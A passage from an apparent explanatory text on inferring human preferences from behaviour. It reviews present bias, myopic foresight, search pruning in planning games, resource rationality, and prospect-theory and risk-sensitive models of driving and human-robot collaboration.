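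Present bias concerns when people enjoy or endure something, and receiving money is not itself such an experience. A participant who takes $20 today may not spend it for a month. She can also borrow and save. Suppose she can choose between $20 today and $22 in three weeks, and can borrow at less than 10% for that period. However impatient she is, she should take the $22, because she can borrow $20 now, repay the loan from the $22 and have money left over. Her choice may therefore depend only on her interest rate, not her patience. Tedious tasks are harder to trade, though Augenblick and colleagues concede that participants could make room for them by skipping their laundry or homework.

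Distrust has the opposite effect. A participant who doubts that the experimenter will pay in a month has a good reason to take the money now, which looks like present bias. Augenblick and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred a certain early payment to a later one with an 80% chance of arriving. When the early payment had a 50% chance and the later one 40%, the same ratio, people seemed more patient, so certainty had been part of the early payment's appeal. Each Week 2 decision about work had only a 9% chance of counting, so no choice guaranteed anyone an easier day. If certainty makes an easy day more tempting, the experiment understates the bias.

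Participants also varied widely around the average. For work, 56% had an estimated b below 0.99, but 29% did more on the day than they had planned. A person's b for money was almost uncorrelated with their b for work (−0.05). The bias was not very stable over time. People who put off work in one of the early decisions were more likely to do so in the matching decision three weeks later (35% against 22%), but the size of the change in the first round did not significantly predict its size in the second. An AI agent that applied the average b of 0.89 to everyone would therefore correct many people in the wrong direction, and one that measured each person's b over a few weeks might not find the same value later.

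### Who accepts commitment

When commitment was free, 47 of the 80 participants (59%) chose it. This share alone is weak evidence that participants preferred commitment, because if each had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven.

The stronger evidence is who chose to commit. In Week 2, two weeks before the offer, people who later committed had cut the day's work by an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Their estimated b was 0.835, against 0.965 for the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Present bias over money did not predict commitment. The result for work depends somewhat on the measure, since simply classifying people as biased or not from the same early data did not predict who would commit.

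Augenblick and colleagues use this link to argue against the explanations that participants put off work because they had learned it was harder than they expected, or because they had been unsure in advance how busy they would be. People who expect to learn something useful should want to keep their options open, so neither explanation predicts that those who changed their minds most would choose to commit in advance. A shortage of time is also unlikely to explain the delays, because participants made their decisions an average of eight hours before the midnight deadline.

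When commitment cost 25 cents, 91% preferred to stay flexible, and when it came with a 25-cent bonus, 90% chose to commit. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people were struggling with self-control, because the stakes were tiny. Among those who committed, the typical change was about three minutes of work moved by a week, and someone could be well aware of her bias and still not pay 25 cents to prevent that.

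Most later experiments with real effort have also found present bias on average, but it is doubtful that present bias fully explains people's inconsistent choices. Gibson and co-authors tested this by observing how people respond to information about their own past choices. Their results rule out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and are consistent with optimism. Optimism could also explain why so few people choose to commit in advance, since someone who expects next week to be easier sees no need to commit.

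Freeman and Laughren study whether people are aware of their own inconsistency, without offering them a way to commit. Participants have several days to complete a task, and their choice to do it or delay reveals how they expect to behave later.

Commitment may also be less useful than people hope. In 2002, Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that deadlines reduced procrastination, especially when someone else imposed them at even intervals. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (2024) repeated one of their studies and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. This result is a reason not to assume that people who ask for a constraint will benefit from it, though it does not undermine the link between bias and commitment in the work experiment.

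### Perfect patience with poor foresight

According to *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), economists now agree that people don't discount at a constant rate and debate which model best explains why. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) offers an explanation in which people do not discount at all.

Suppose a perfectly patient person tries to imagine how good a future reward will be. Her impression, s, equals the true value plus a random error, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t. She also knows the average value of rewards of this kind, μ, and how much they vary. The less reliable her impression is, the more she should rely on the average. By Bayes' rule, her best estimate is

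μ + D(t) · (s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

Here α is the variance that one period of delay adds to the error, divided by the variance of the rewards. If μ is zero, her average estimate of a reward worth u is u/(1 + αt). This is the hyperbolic formula, with α in place of k, even though she cares about the future as much as the present.

Her preferences therefore reverse like a hyperbolic discounter's. When the smaller, earlier reward is immediately available, she sees its full value, while her estimate of the larger one is still skewed towards the average.

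Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who believes that such people genuinely prefer earlier rewards. They prove that if he fits a standard model to the choices, he will estimate a discount function equal to D(t). His model will predict the choices correctly, so he cannot discover his mistake by checking its predictions.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to see whether people choose commitment. Gabaix and Laibson's patient person never does, because she will know more later. They note that economists rarely find people willing to pay for commitment, and cite the work experiment as an example. But poor foresight alone does not easily explain the participants who did commit in that experiment, since they gave up flexibility for nothing in return and were the ones who had changed their plans most. Participants had also just done 20 tasks before each set of decisions,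 so they can hardly have forgotten what the work was like. They may still have misjudged how busy they would be the following week.

The explanations also differ in that better information should make a person with poor foresight more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which some participants had to wait an hour before dividing work between the present and a later date. Those who waited had a measured discount rate 16 percentage points lower. But the wait might also have weakened a temptation, so this result fits both explanations. They differ more clearly over things that are mildly good but worse than is usual for their kind. If an outing is worth 0.5 and such outings are worth 1 on average, a patient person with poor foresight would overrate it when it is far away, while a discounter with accurate foresight would underrate it.

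The two explanations call for different kinds of help from an AI agent. Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. She would lose 2 units of utility by steering around it and 4 by hitting it. But potholes are usually small and hard to judge from afar, so she expects to lose only 1.3 on average by hitting it, and she drives on. A self-driving car that interpreted her choice as a preference for the present would conclude that she doesn't much mind damage a few seconds from now, and would hit the next pothole. It should instead use its better view of the road to steer around the pothole, as she would if she could see it clearly.

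Suppose a participant in the work experiment planned 25 tasks for today but now wants to do 21, and an assistant manages her schedule. If she knows what next week will be like and cares more about having an easy afternoon, the assistant should respect that, unless she has asked it to hold her to the plan. If she has underestimated next week's workload, the assistant should show her the calendar and let her decide again. Holding her to the original 25 would be a poor way to correct that mistake, because she knew even less when she made the plan.

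### Inferring the discount function from a known reward

In most work on IRL, the observer assumes a discount function and infers the reward. If the reward is known, the same kind of data can reveal the discount function instead. Suppose an observer knows the cost curve from the work experiment, with c = 1.59, and sees a participant plan 25 tasks for each date but do 21.5 on the day and leave 28.5. At the participant's preferred split, moving a little work from one date to the other makes no difference to the total cost. With γ = 1, this gives

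b = ((21.5 + 10) / (28.5 + 10))^0.59 = 0.89

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) applies the same idea to tasks in which each action affects what the person can do next. Its method takes as input the reward function and the times at which the person switches from one action to another. The person switches when the new action becomes better than the old one, so at that moment the two must have equal Q-values. The algorithm searches for the discount function that minimises the sum of squared differences between these Q-values over all the switches.

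In a simple case, a person chooses between 6 points now and 10 points after a delay. If she waits at most five days, then 10/(1 + 5k) = 6, and k is 0.13. Schultheis and colleagues use a more flexible curve, 1/(1 + t/m)ⁿ, which has two unknown numbers and so needs at least two different switching points. The ordinary hyperbola is the case n = 1, but their tasks have no fixed end, so n must be greater than 1.

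They tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, a person repeatedly chooses whether to spend her income or invest it at a changing rate of interest. In the other, she moves along a line between a small reward nearby and a large one farther away. They generated switching times from a known discount function, added random errors, and compared how well different values of m and n fitted the resulting times. The best-fitting values were close to the true ones. They had no data from human participants. The method also assumes that people act optimally given their discount function.

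Applying Schultheis and colleagues' model to the work experiment would require another change. They treat discounting as a response to the risk that the task will end, when the person does not know how high that risk is. The longer the task continues, the safer it seems, so their simulated person becomes more patient and switches from small, early rewards to larger, later ones. The participants who put off their Greek transcription did the reverse. The model cannot produce their behaviour because it measures delay from the start of the task, so a person who makes a plan then has no reason to abandon it later. An observer of the work experiment would have to measure delay from the moment of each choice and decide whether participants foresee their own changes of mind. Even with the correct discount function, the observer, like the confused social scientist, could not tell from it whether a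 participant wanted an easier day or had misjudged the next week.

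## Planning games in which people stop looking ahead

A planning game removes most of the doubt that the work experiment left about why people choose as they do. The player is paid at the end, so she has no reason to prefer early points, and she can find out where each move leads. If she wants the money but keeps choosing early points, she has probably not looked far enough ahead. Researchers have used such games to study where people stop looking ahead, and they disagree about whether stopping there is a mistake.

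### A game that exposes a short horizon

A game can expose short-sighted play only if some moves have a misleading first payoff. In the made-up game below, the player chooses A, B or C, then one of two branches, and then collects a final payoff.

```
Start
├── A  +5
│      ├── −8   then −4     total −7
│      └── −10  then +2     total −3
├── B  +1
│      ├── +3   then −6     total −2
│      └── −2   then +2     total +1
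└── C  −6
       ├── +4   then −5     total −7
       └── −2   then +20    total +12
```

A starts with a gain and leads only to losses. C starts with a loss, but the largest prize lies behind it. A player's first move depends on how many steps she considers, counting the present one:

| Steps considered | Best total in view through A | Through B | Through C | First move | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
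| One | 5 | 1 | −6 | A | −7 |
| Two | −3 | 4 | −2 | B | 1 |
| Three | −3 | 1 | 12 | C | 12 |

The final scores are based on a player looking the same number of steps ahead before every move. The player who looks two steps ahead enters B for the +3, then sees the −6 behind it and takes the other branch. When only two steps remain, she plans as well as someone who looks further ahead, so the early moves of a long round give the most information about how far ahead she looks.

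The experimenter cannot tell from one round what kind of planner she is, however. Suppose another player can look three steps ahead but stops searching a branch whenever she meets a loss of 6 or more. She values C at −6, so she also chooses B. The experimenter can distinguish the two players by changing the losses on the way to the large prize from −6 and −2 to −4 and −4. The route still totals 12, but neither loss is now large enough to stop the second player's search, so she switches to C, while the player who looks only two steps ahead stays with B.

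### Stopping at a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people stop searching in this way, which they call *pruning* the decision tree. They taught 46 volunteers at University College London a map of six positions, each with two exits. Once a participant could reliably reach a target in a set number of moves, the researchers attached a fixed payoff to every exit: a gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a large loss. Each round began at a random position and lasted two to eight moves, with 256 possible sequences in the longest rounds. In half the rounds, participants had to enter their last two to four moves in one go, so they could not react to each payoff as it came. Participants earned up to £20 for their play and £10 for time and travel.

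The large loss was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the third, so the cost of avoiding it differed between groups. From one position with three moves to go, a player could take the large loss, lose another 20 pence and then gain 140, or take a safer route that lost 20 overall. When the large loss was 140, both routes lost 20 pence overall, so avoiding it cost nothing. When it was 70, the route through the loss earned 50 pence, which was 70 more than the safer route.

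When the three-move problem was presented on its own, participants facing the smaller loss could accept it. When the same problem came at the end of a five-move round, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed it.

Huys and colleagues compared several models of the search. Their main one gives each move the value

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − x) · max Q(s′, a′)

where x is the probability that the player stops searching after that move and counts everything beyond it as zero. If x is 0, she searches to the end. If x is the same after every move, the formula is identical to steep discounting with a factor of 1 − x, even though she doesn't care less about later money. The pruning model has two values of x, one for large losses and one for all other payoffs.

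A route that loses 70 pence, loses 20 and then gains 140 is worth 50 pence. If x were, for example, 0.2 everywhere, the route would seem to be worth −70 + 0.8 × (−20 + 0.8 × 140), or about 4 pence. If x were 0.5 after the large loss and 0.2 elsewhere, it would seem to be worth −24 pence.

A model that searched to the end gave the higher value to the move participants chose in 77% of cases. Adding a uniform stopping probability improved the fit, and adding a separate probability for large losses improved it again, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other payoffs.

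The best model matched 91% of choices, but it had to include an attraction to positions that had paid well in the past. From one position, a move that cost 20 pence gave access to the gain of 140 pence. Participants made this move about 90% of the time when they had enough moves left to collect the gain. They still made it about 40% of the time when it was their last move and the other option would have earned them 20 pence. A short planning horizon can't explain this error, because there were no later moves to consider. Huys and colleagues calculated the 91% from the same choices they used to fit the model, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict new behaviour.

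People might also avoid large losses because a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. If a player ignores a gain of 140 that follows a loss of 100, she values the sequence at −100. She would value it the same if she considered both payoffs but felt the loss as 240. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models in which each payoff could have its own subjective weight. Participants weighed the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but adding pruning to these models still improved the fit.

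The distinction matters for reward inference because a person may want to avoid losses for their own sake, whereas pruning only reflects how she plans. An AI agent that mistook pruning for a dislike of losses would keep her away from losses she would gladly accept if she saw what came next.

Huys and colleagues call the pruning a reflex because they found no evidence that it weakened when it reduced participants' payoffs more. But with only 15 or 16 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants also had only 24 practice rounds with the payoffs to learn that avoiding the loss left them worse off overall.

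### Recording the search as well as the choice

Huys and colleagues had to infer the search from the moves, but a task that Callaway, Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths introduced in 2017 records part of the search directly. In *Mouselab-MDP*, a participant guides a spider from the centre of a web to its edge. Each location on the way holds a gain or a loss, which stays hidden until the participant pays one game dollar to click on it. The participant cannot uncover any more locations once the spider starts to move.

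In the version built to study short-sightedness, payoffs are plus or minus 2 or 4 at the first step, 4 or 8 at the second, and 24 or 48 at the third. All four values at a step are equally likely. Before any clicks, then, every route is worth zero on average. If a click reveals a gain, the participant can go and collect it, and if it reveals a loss, she can take a route that avoids it. Looking at one location therefore improves her expected result by a quarter of the sum of its two possible gains:

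| Location | Possible gains | Expected benefit of looking | After the $1 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 2 or 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second step | 4 or 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Third step | 24 or 48 | 18 | 17 |

In *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues describe the best strategy for a player who wants the most money, which is to look first at the final locations, at the edge of the web, and stop looking as soon as one shows $48. They count a participant as short-sighted if she looks only at payoffs one step away. In the first round, 38% of the participants who received no training did so. Some of them stopped at the first gain they found, some compared all the nearest payoffs, and some looked at just one.

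Clicks help show whether a participant passed up a reward because she didn't look far enough ahead or because she didn't value it. Suppose she moves the spider away from a route that ends in $48. If she had uncovered the $48, her move is evidence that she doesn't want the money or that she made a mistake. If she hadn't uncovered it, her move is no evidence that she doesn't value it, because as far as she knew, the location was worth zero on average. An observer who saw only the spider's path couldn't tell these cases apart.

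But choosing not to look also has more than one explanation. Let v be what a game dollar is worth to the participant and c the effort of looking at a final location, measured on the same scale. A first look is worthwhile if 17v > c. If she doesn't look, either the effort is high or she hardly cares about the money. We can infer only the ratio of c to v from clicks alone, just as we can infer only the product of β and the reward from choices alone. Payment helps to fix v if participants care about it.

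Clicks also record thought imperfectly. A participant may uncover a payoff and ignore it, or plan in her head which locations to open. Outside the laboratory, people usually plan without paying a fee or clicking.

### Inferring the cost of looking ahead

Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs*, applies IRL to the clicks in Mouselab-MDP. The payoffs are known, and the unknown is what each participant experiences as the cost of planning. The model has five possible costs:

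- a cost that rises with the number of steps ahead
- a general cost for every click
- a cost for the distance the mouse travels
- a cost for opening a location when nothing leading to it is open
- a cost for opening a location before the end of the web when nothing beyond it is open

The value of a click is the expected improvement in the route minus these costs. For simplicity, the model calculates the improvement as if the participant will stop looking after that click. The participant then picks each click by noisy-rational choice, with stopping as one of the options.

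Felso estimated each participant's costs by trying four levels of noise and six values for each of the five weights, 31,104 combinations in all. For each combination, the model gives the probability of every click the participant made. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record, and the estimate is the combination that makes this probability highest. Felso used only the last 20 of 40 rounds because participants were not told the range of payoffs and needed time to learn it.

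Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020) suggest in *Measuring the costs of planning*, an early report of the method, that a higher cost of considering the future may explain both short-sighted looking and acting without any planning. The arithmetic supports the link to acting without planning more directly. Suppose each step of distance adds a cost of w. After the fee, a first look is worth 0.5 − w at the nearest locations and 17 − 3w at the final ones. The nearest locations are better only when w is above 8.25, and by then neither is worth a click. With this cost alone and no noise, a player would switch from looking at the final locations to looking at nothing as w increased. The model needs noise or one of its other costs to explain people who look only at the nearest locations.

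Felso's first experiment, with 122 participants, showed how hard the costs are to tell apart. The model with all five costs fitted best when the same model was used for everyone, but simpler models did better when each person could have a different one. The most common of these included only the cost of moving the mouse and best explained about 19% of participants. The final locations are farther away on the screen as well as in the game, so some apparent short-sightedness may be a reluctance to move the mouse.

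Felso added a discount factor and diminishing returns from money to the model, which substantially improved the fit. But simulated players based on this larger model were a poor match for participants' clicks on the final locations, with a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.59 for the model with costs alone. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether participants found the far payoffs harder to consider or gave them less weight.

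The best check on the method came from a second experiment, in which Felso set how long 335 participants had to wait after each click. Some had to wait much longer after opening distant locations, for example 17 seconds at the edge of the web and 7 seconds near the centre. These known delays help test estimates of the burden of planning, just as known rewards help test estimates of reward, although waiting for a timer is not the same as thinking hard.

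Participants with a higher imposed cost for distance looked at the final locations less often, as intended. A prediction based on all the estimated costs, the noise level and the order of the rounds accounted for only 13% of the variation in the distance cost that Felso had imposed. It sorted participants into high and low groups with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates in the two groups) of 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. For the general cost per click, its balanced accuracy was 51%, no better than guessing. The method can therefore roughly indicate who finds looking ahead costly, but it can't give a precise figure for any one person.

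### Training people to look further

If the horizon measured in a game were a fixed trait, practice should not change it much. In an experiment with about 50 people per condition, Lieder and colleagues tested a computer tutor that gave participants feedback on their clicks. After a poor click, the tutor highlighted a better one and made the participant wait at least two seconds, with longer waits for worse mistakes.

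In the first experiment, participants played 31 rounds of the spider game with or without the tutor. Even without it, many became less short-sighted:

| Strategy | First round, no tutor | Last round, no tutor | First round, tutor group | Last round, tutor group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the nearest payoffs | 38% | 9% | 45% | 0% |
| Moves without looking | 34% | 26% | 29% | 6% |
| Near-best strategy, starting from the end | 0% | 26% | 0% | 51% |

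In the test after training, the tutor group earned 36.2 game dollars a round and the other group earned 24.6. The significance test for this difference appears to treat every round as a separate observation, although the rounds came from only about 100 people, so it overstates how certain the difference is. The figures for changes in strategy do not have this problem, because they are counts of people rather than rounds.

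In the second experiment, participants trained on a three-step flight-planning task and then played a five-step version of the spider game without feedback. Those who had used the tutor earned more per round (37.4 against 27.4) and were less likely to begin by looking at a payoff one step away (2% against 15%). The third experiment found that the benefit lasted about 24 hours, but its size is unclear because the printed averages, 39.9 and 39.1, are too close to fit the reported test result.

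In the fourth experiment, one group read advice to set a goal by looking at the final payoffs first. A second group read the advice and practised with the tutor, and a third read it and watched a video of the best strategy. A day later, the first group earned 24.2 a round, the second 38.0 and the third 38.8. Because practice with feedback was no better than a video, participants probably needed to see how to apply a simple rule, rather than to build up a greater capacity to think ahead.

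These results make it hard to treat a measured planning horizon as a stable trait. In the first round, 38% of the untrained group looked short-sighted, but only 9% did 30 rounds later. Some of the early behaviour may also have been reasonable, since a participant who doesn't yet know that the largest payoffs are at the end has little reason to start there. Ignorance is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because people who only read the advice did much worse than those who had seen it in use.

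The rule that participants learned also suits this game. Felso fitted the cost model to data from a version in which the largest payoffs came at the first step. The estimated weight on the last of the five costs, which favours working backwards from the end, averaged 1.2 in that version and 4.3 when the largest payoffs came last. The two versions had different participants, but the weights probably differed because each group adapted its search to where the largest payoffs were. The estimate of what is meant to be a personal cost therefore depends partly on the game.

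Felso also tested whether the estimated costs relate to life outside the game. In a study of 710 people, adding them to age, gender and a test of reasoning did not improve predictions of any of 15 other measures, including how far people said they plan ahead and consider future consequences. The costs may still be related to everyday planning, since questionnaires have their own errors. Nobody had established that a person tested twice would get similar estimates, which Felso names as a major weakness of the study. Lieder and colleagues also leave open how well the game reveals short-sightedness in daily life.

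### Whether stopping early is an error

Under Lieder and Griffiths' theory of *resource rationality*, people should consider a possible course of action only if the expected improvement in their decision justifies the time and mental effort. By this standard, a player who stops looking ahead early may be making the best use of limited mental capacity. The effort required grows quickly as players look further ahead, and in one of Huys and colleagues' three-move problems, stopping at the large loss removed almost half the work without lowering the best available score.

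The stakes in these games are also small. In Felso's first experiment, five game dollars were worth one cent. The first look at a final payoff was worth 17 game dollars after the fee, which raised expected earnings by 3.4 cents, so someone who would rather save the effort is not obviously making a mistake. Evidence that people plan less when planning is more burdensome also supports the theory. In 2016, Keramati and colleagues reported that people planned fewer steps ahead under time pressure, and participants in Felso's second experiment looked at distant payoffs less often when they had to wait longer to see them.

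Pruning is harder to reconcile with the theory. If participants were weighing the benefits of pruning against its drawbacks, they should have pruned less when it hurt their results more, but Huys and colleagues found no sign of this. A defender could reply that deciding when to prune also takes effort, so stopping the search at large losses may be a good general rule, even if it does badly in a game designed to punish it. But participants would still have made avoidable losses in this game.

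The training results can be interpreted in two ways. Watching a video cannot have lowered the cost of clicking, yet participants who watched one earned far more than those who only read the advice. This suggests that many had been wrong about where to look, rather than unwilling to make the effort. But working out a good strategy is also demanding, and participants who watched the video no longer had to do it. Their first strategies may therefore have been reasonable for people who had not yet found a better one.

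A deeper objection to resource rationality is that, for nearly any point at which a player stops looking ahead, the observer can choose a penalty for thinking that makes stopping there the best decision. This is a milder form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with an unknown penalty in place of an unknown planner. The theory can be tested only if something other than the player's choices, such as a timer, a deadline or a second task, limits which penalties the observer can choose.

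An observer inferring rewards must keep the payoff separate from the effort of thinking, but doesn't have to decide whether stopping early was an error. Suppose looking three steps ahead takes a person effort equivalent to 6 points, and she ignores prizes there that are worth 5. A model that subtracts the effort from the prize will score it at −1. An AI agent trained on that score would not fetch the prize, although the agent can do the search itself and she would be pleased to have the 5 points. The effort matters only if she has to do the thinking, for instance if the agent asks her to check its plan or trains her to plan further ahead. Lieder and colleagues' participants earned more after training, but their scores did not include the effort this took.

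## Driving and working with a robot under risk

In the planning games, participants could find out the exact reward for each route. Drivers and people who work beside robots also have to judge probabilities. A driver who keeps well behind the car in front may be especially averse to crashing, or may overestimate how likely a crash is. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) watched people drive in a simulator and inferred both what they wanted and how they treated risk. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) instead set the payoffs themselves and measured how people's choices departed from the best ones.

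### One gamble, two predictions

The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A person who ranks gambles by expected value alone is *risk-neutral*. The usual noisy-rational model assumes people are risk-neutral apart from random errors.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, changes both the payoffs and the probabilities. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) summarises its main assumptions. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they become less sensitive to differences further from that point. They show *loss aversion*, meaning that a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. They also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, which is called *probability weighting*. In symbols:

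v(x) = x^α for a gain, and −λ(−x)^α for a loss

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η)

Here λ is the strength of loss aversion, and α and η control how far people distort payoffs and probabilities. Kwon and colleagues let α and η differ between gains and losses. If a gamble has several possible gains, the theory ranks them from best to worst. The weight on each gain is w applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the chance of doing better. This weighting makes the theory "cumulative" and stops it from predicting that people will choose an option that is worse whatever happens.

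Kwon and colleagues give the example of choosing between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble has an expected value of $104, so a noisy-rational chooser with β = 0.1 takes it 60% of the time. Lowering β only moves that rate closer to 50%, so no value of β makes the certain $100 the more likely choice.

Prospect theory predicts the opposite. With α = 0.88 and η = 0.61, the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, an 80% chance has a weight of 0.607. The gamble is then worth 0.607 × 130^0.88 = 44.0, compared with 100^0.88 = 57.5 for the certain sum. With β = 0.1 again, the choice formula gives a 79% chance that she takes the $100. Most of the change comes from the weighting, because at the true probability of 80% the gamble would be worth 58.0, slightly more than the certain sum.

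Suppose the uncertain prize is a bicycle that she values at $130, and an observer has to infer its value. If he assumes noisy-rational choice with β = 0.1 and sees her take the $100 in 79% of cases, he will conclude that the bicycle is worth only $108 to her. An AI agent using that estimate, with a certain choice between getting her the bicycle and getting her $115, would give her the money. This is the wrong choice because the inferred reward includes her attitude to risk, even though neither option is risky.

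In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this error in robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. They trained reward models on comparisons by simulated, risk-sensitive raters. Models based on prospect theory led to substantially less regret than those based on expected utility. The researchers describe the experiments as preliminary.

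### Stopping at a yellow light

In Kwon and colleagues' first study, 30 people answered an online survey about driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would pay a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine.

The researchers set the light to turn red either 5% or 95% of the time, and gave participants either eight seconds to decide or as long as they liked. Participants received either no information about the odds, the exact probability, or a record of what had happened to earlier drivers (for example, that the light had turned red for 19 of 380 cars).

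Most participants chose to stop in every condition, although stopping was the better choice when the light usually turned red and the worse one when it rarely did. Neither time pressure nor the form of the information changed the majority's choice. However, question order could have affected both comparisons, because everyone answered the timed questions first and received the exact probability last. In separate trials where one option was much better than the other, participants chose the better one 93% of the time, so they generally understood the payoffs.

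Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the shares of people who stopped and accelerated. They measured error as the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is lower when the predicted shares are closer to the actual ones. The prospect-theory model averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. The difference came entirely from the cases where the light rarely turned red.

This comparison is weak evidence for the prospect-theory model, because each condition has only two options and so yields a single number, the share of people who stopped. The prospect-theory model has five parameters besides the noise level, so it can match almost any share, whereas the noisy-rational model can never give the worse option a probability above one half. The noisy-rational model therefore fits poorly mainly because most people chose the worse option. The fitted curves suggest that drivers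 overestimated both the chance of a red light and the penalty for running it, but a single share is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

In another experiment, seventeen people played two maze games. In each game, the maze had a 95% chance of being one version and a 5% chance of being another. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's route through one game and used them to predict that person's route through the other, which is a harder test than predicting the data used for fitting. The prospect-theory model predicted better on average.

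A general dislike of risk is also not enough to explain the choices in the test maze. Twelve of the 17 players chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. But 15 of the 17 chose a safe route over one that offered 1.6 points with a 5% chance of losing 10, although the safe route was worth less on average. Overweighting small probabilities can explain both choices. With the typical values from the $130 gamble, a 5% chance has a weight of 13%, so the gamble for 25 points is worth 2.2 to a player and the certain 2 points are worth 1.8.

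### Building a tower with a robot

Kwon and colleagues then tested whether a robot with the better model would be a better partner. A person and a robot arm stacked five cups into one of two towers. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one took less effort and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so its expected value was 21 points.

Fifty people first made this choice online after watching five videos of each tower, and most chose the stable one. According to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, 84% did so in preliminary studies. The noisy-rational model's log divergence was −1.3, about the same as predicting an even split, compared with −8.7 for the prospect-theory model. The significance test for this difference has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches 30 samples from the fitting procedure rather than 50 people, so the test appears to count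 those samples as observations.

The result is also weaker evidence for prospect theory than the fit suggests. With the typical parameter values, a 20% chance has a weight of 26%, and the unstable tower is worth 15.7 compared with 14.0 for the stable one, so the theory predicts that people will choose the unstable tower, which most rejected. It can predict the stable tower if people are less sensitive to large gains, or if they regard the guaranteed 20 points as already theirs and a collapse as a loss. But the reference point in Kwon and colleagues' model is zero, so loss aversion does not affect its predictions for this task.

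People may simply have misjudged the odds. The stable tower is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other tower has less than a 19% chance of standing, and five videos are too few to tell 19% from 20%.

Ten people from Stanford University then worked with the real robot. After ten practice trials, each built one tower with a robot using the noisy-rational model and one with a robot using the prospect-theory model. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot predicted that they would build the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to change course.

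People finished sooner with the prospect-theory robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues used this distance to measure safety, since interference made the robot take longer paths. They report both differences as significant at the 5% level, but the test statistic for distance, 2.24 with nine degrees of freedom, gives a two-sided p of about 0.052. Participants also rated this robot as more efficient and somewhat preferred working with it.

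A correct prediction clearly helped, but the experiment cannot show that the robot needed prospect theory to make it, because a robot that counted earlier choices would also have predicted that people would choose the stable tower. Neither robot inferred what people wanted, because the researchers gave both robots the payoffs and the odds. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) is a pilot study that gathers data on how people perceive probability in tasks where people and robots exert force on each other.

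### Following an erratic driver

Majumdar and colleagues took on the harder problem of inferring payoffs and attitudes to risk together. Ten people used a joystick to follow a simulated car as closely as they could without passing it. Every two seconds, the leading car randomly kept its speed, sped up, slowed down (only 2.5% of the time) or moved to one side. Participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities.

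The model describes drivers in terms of cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. Instead of weighting probabilities by a fixed formula, it assumes that a driver has a set of probability distributions in mind and prepares for the worst of them:

perceived cost = the highest value, over every distribution p in the set, of Σ p(j) · cost(j)

The sum runs over the leader's possible manoeuvres j. If the set contains only the true distribution, the driver is risk-neutral. If it contains every distribution, she prepares for the worst manoeuvre, however unlikely it is. Suppose hanging back has a cost of 4, and following closely has a cost of 100 if the leader slows down and 0 otherwise. If the true probability of slowing is 2.5%, following closely has an average cost of 2.5, so a risk-neutral driver stays close. If the set includes distributions with up to a 10% chance of slowing, the perceived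 cost is 10 and she hangs back.

The driver would behave the same way if she knew the true probability but minded the collision four times as much. To tell these two explanations apart, Majumdar and colleagues divided the driving into phases. Just after the leader chooses a manoeuvre, the driver reacts to something she can see, so her moves reveal her cost function. Just before the leader's next choice, she has to prepare for something unknown, so her moves also reflect how she treats risk. The algorithm first infers the cost function from her reactions. It then starts with every possible probability distribution and removes those that don't fit how she prepared.

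This separation depends on reactions that show how bad a collision would be. A driver who never comes close to a collision provides little direct evidence of this, so the algorithm has to extrapolate from an assumed formula for how bad an outcome is.

Majumdar and colleagues fitted the model to one minute of driving and used it to predict the next minute. It predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten participants, by about 30% in the best case. For one participant, its error was about twice the risk-neutral model's, 11.6 against 5.6, perhaps because there was too little data to narrow down the set. Averaged over all ten participants, the two models' errors were almost equal, at 5.9 and 6.0.

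An extended study by Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, gave more consistent results. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a more realistic simulator, and the risk-sensitive model assumed they could plan for two of the leader's manoeuvres instead of one. This model predicted following distance better than the risk-neutral model for all ten drivers, by 3% to 22%.

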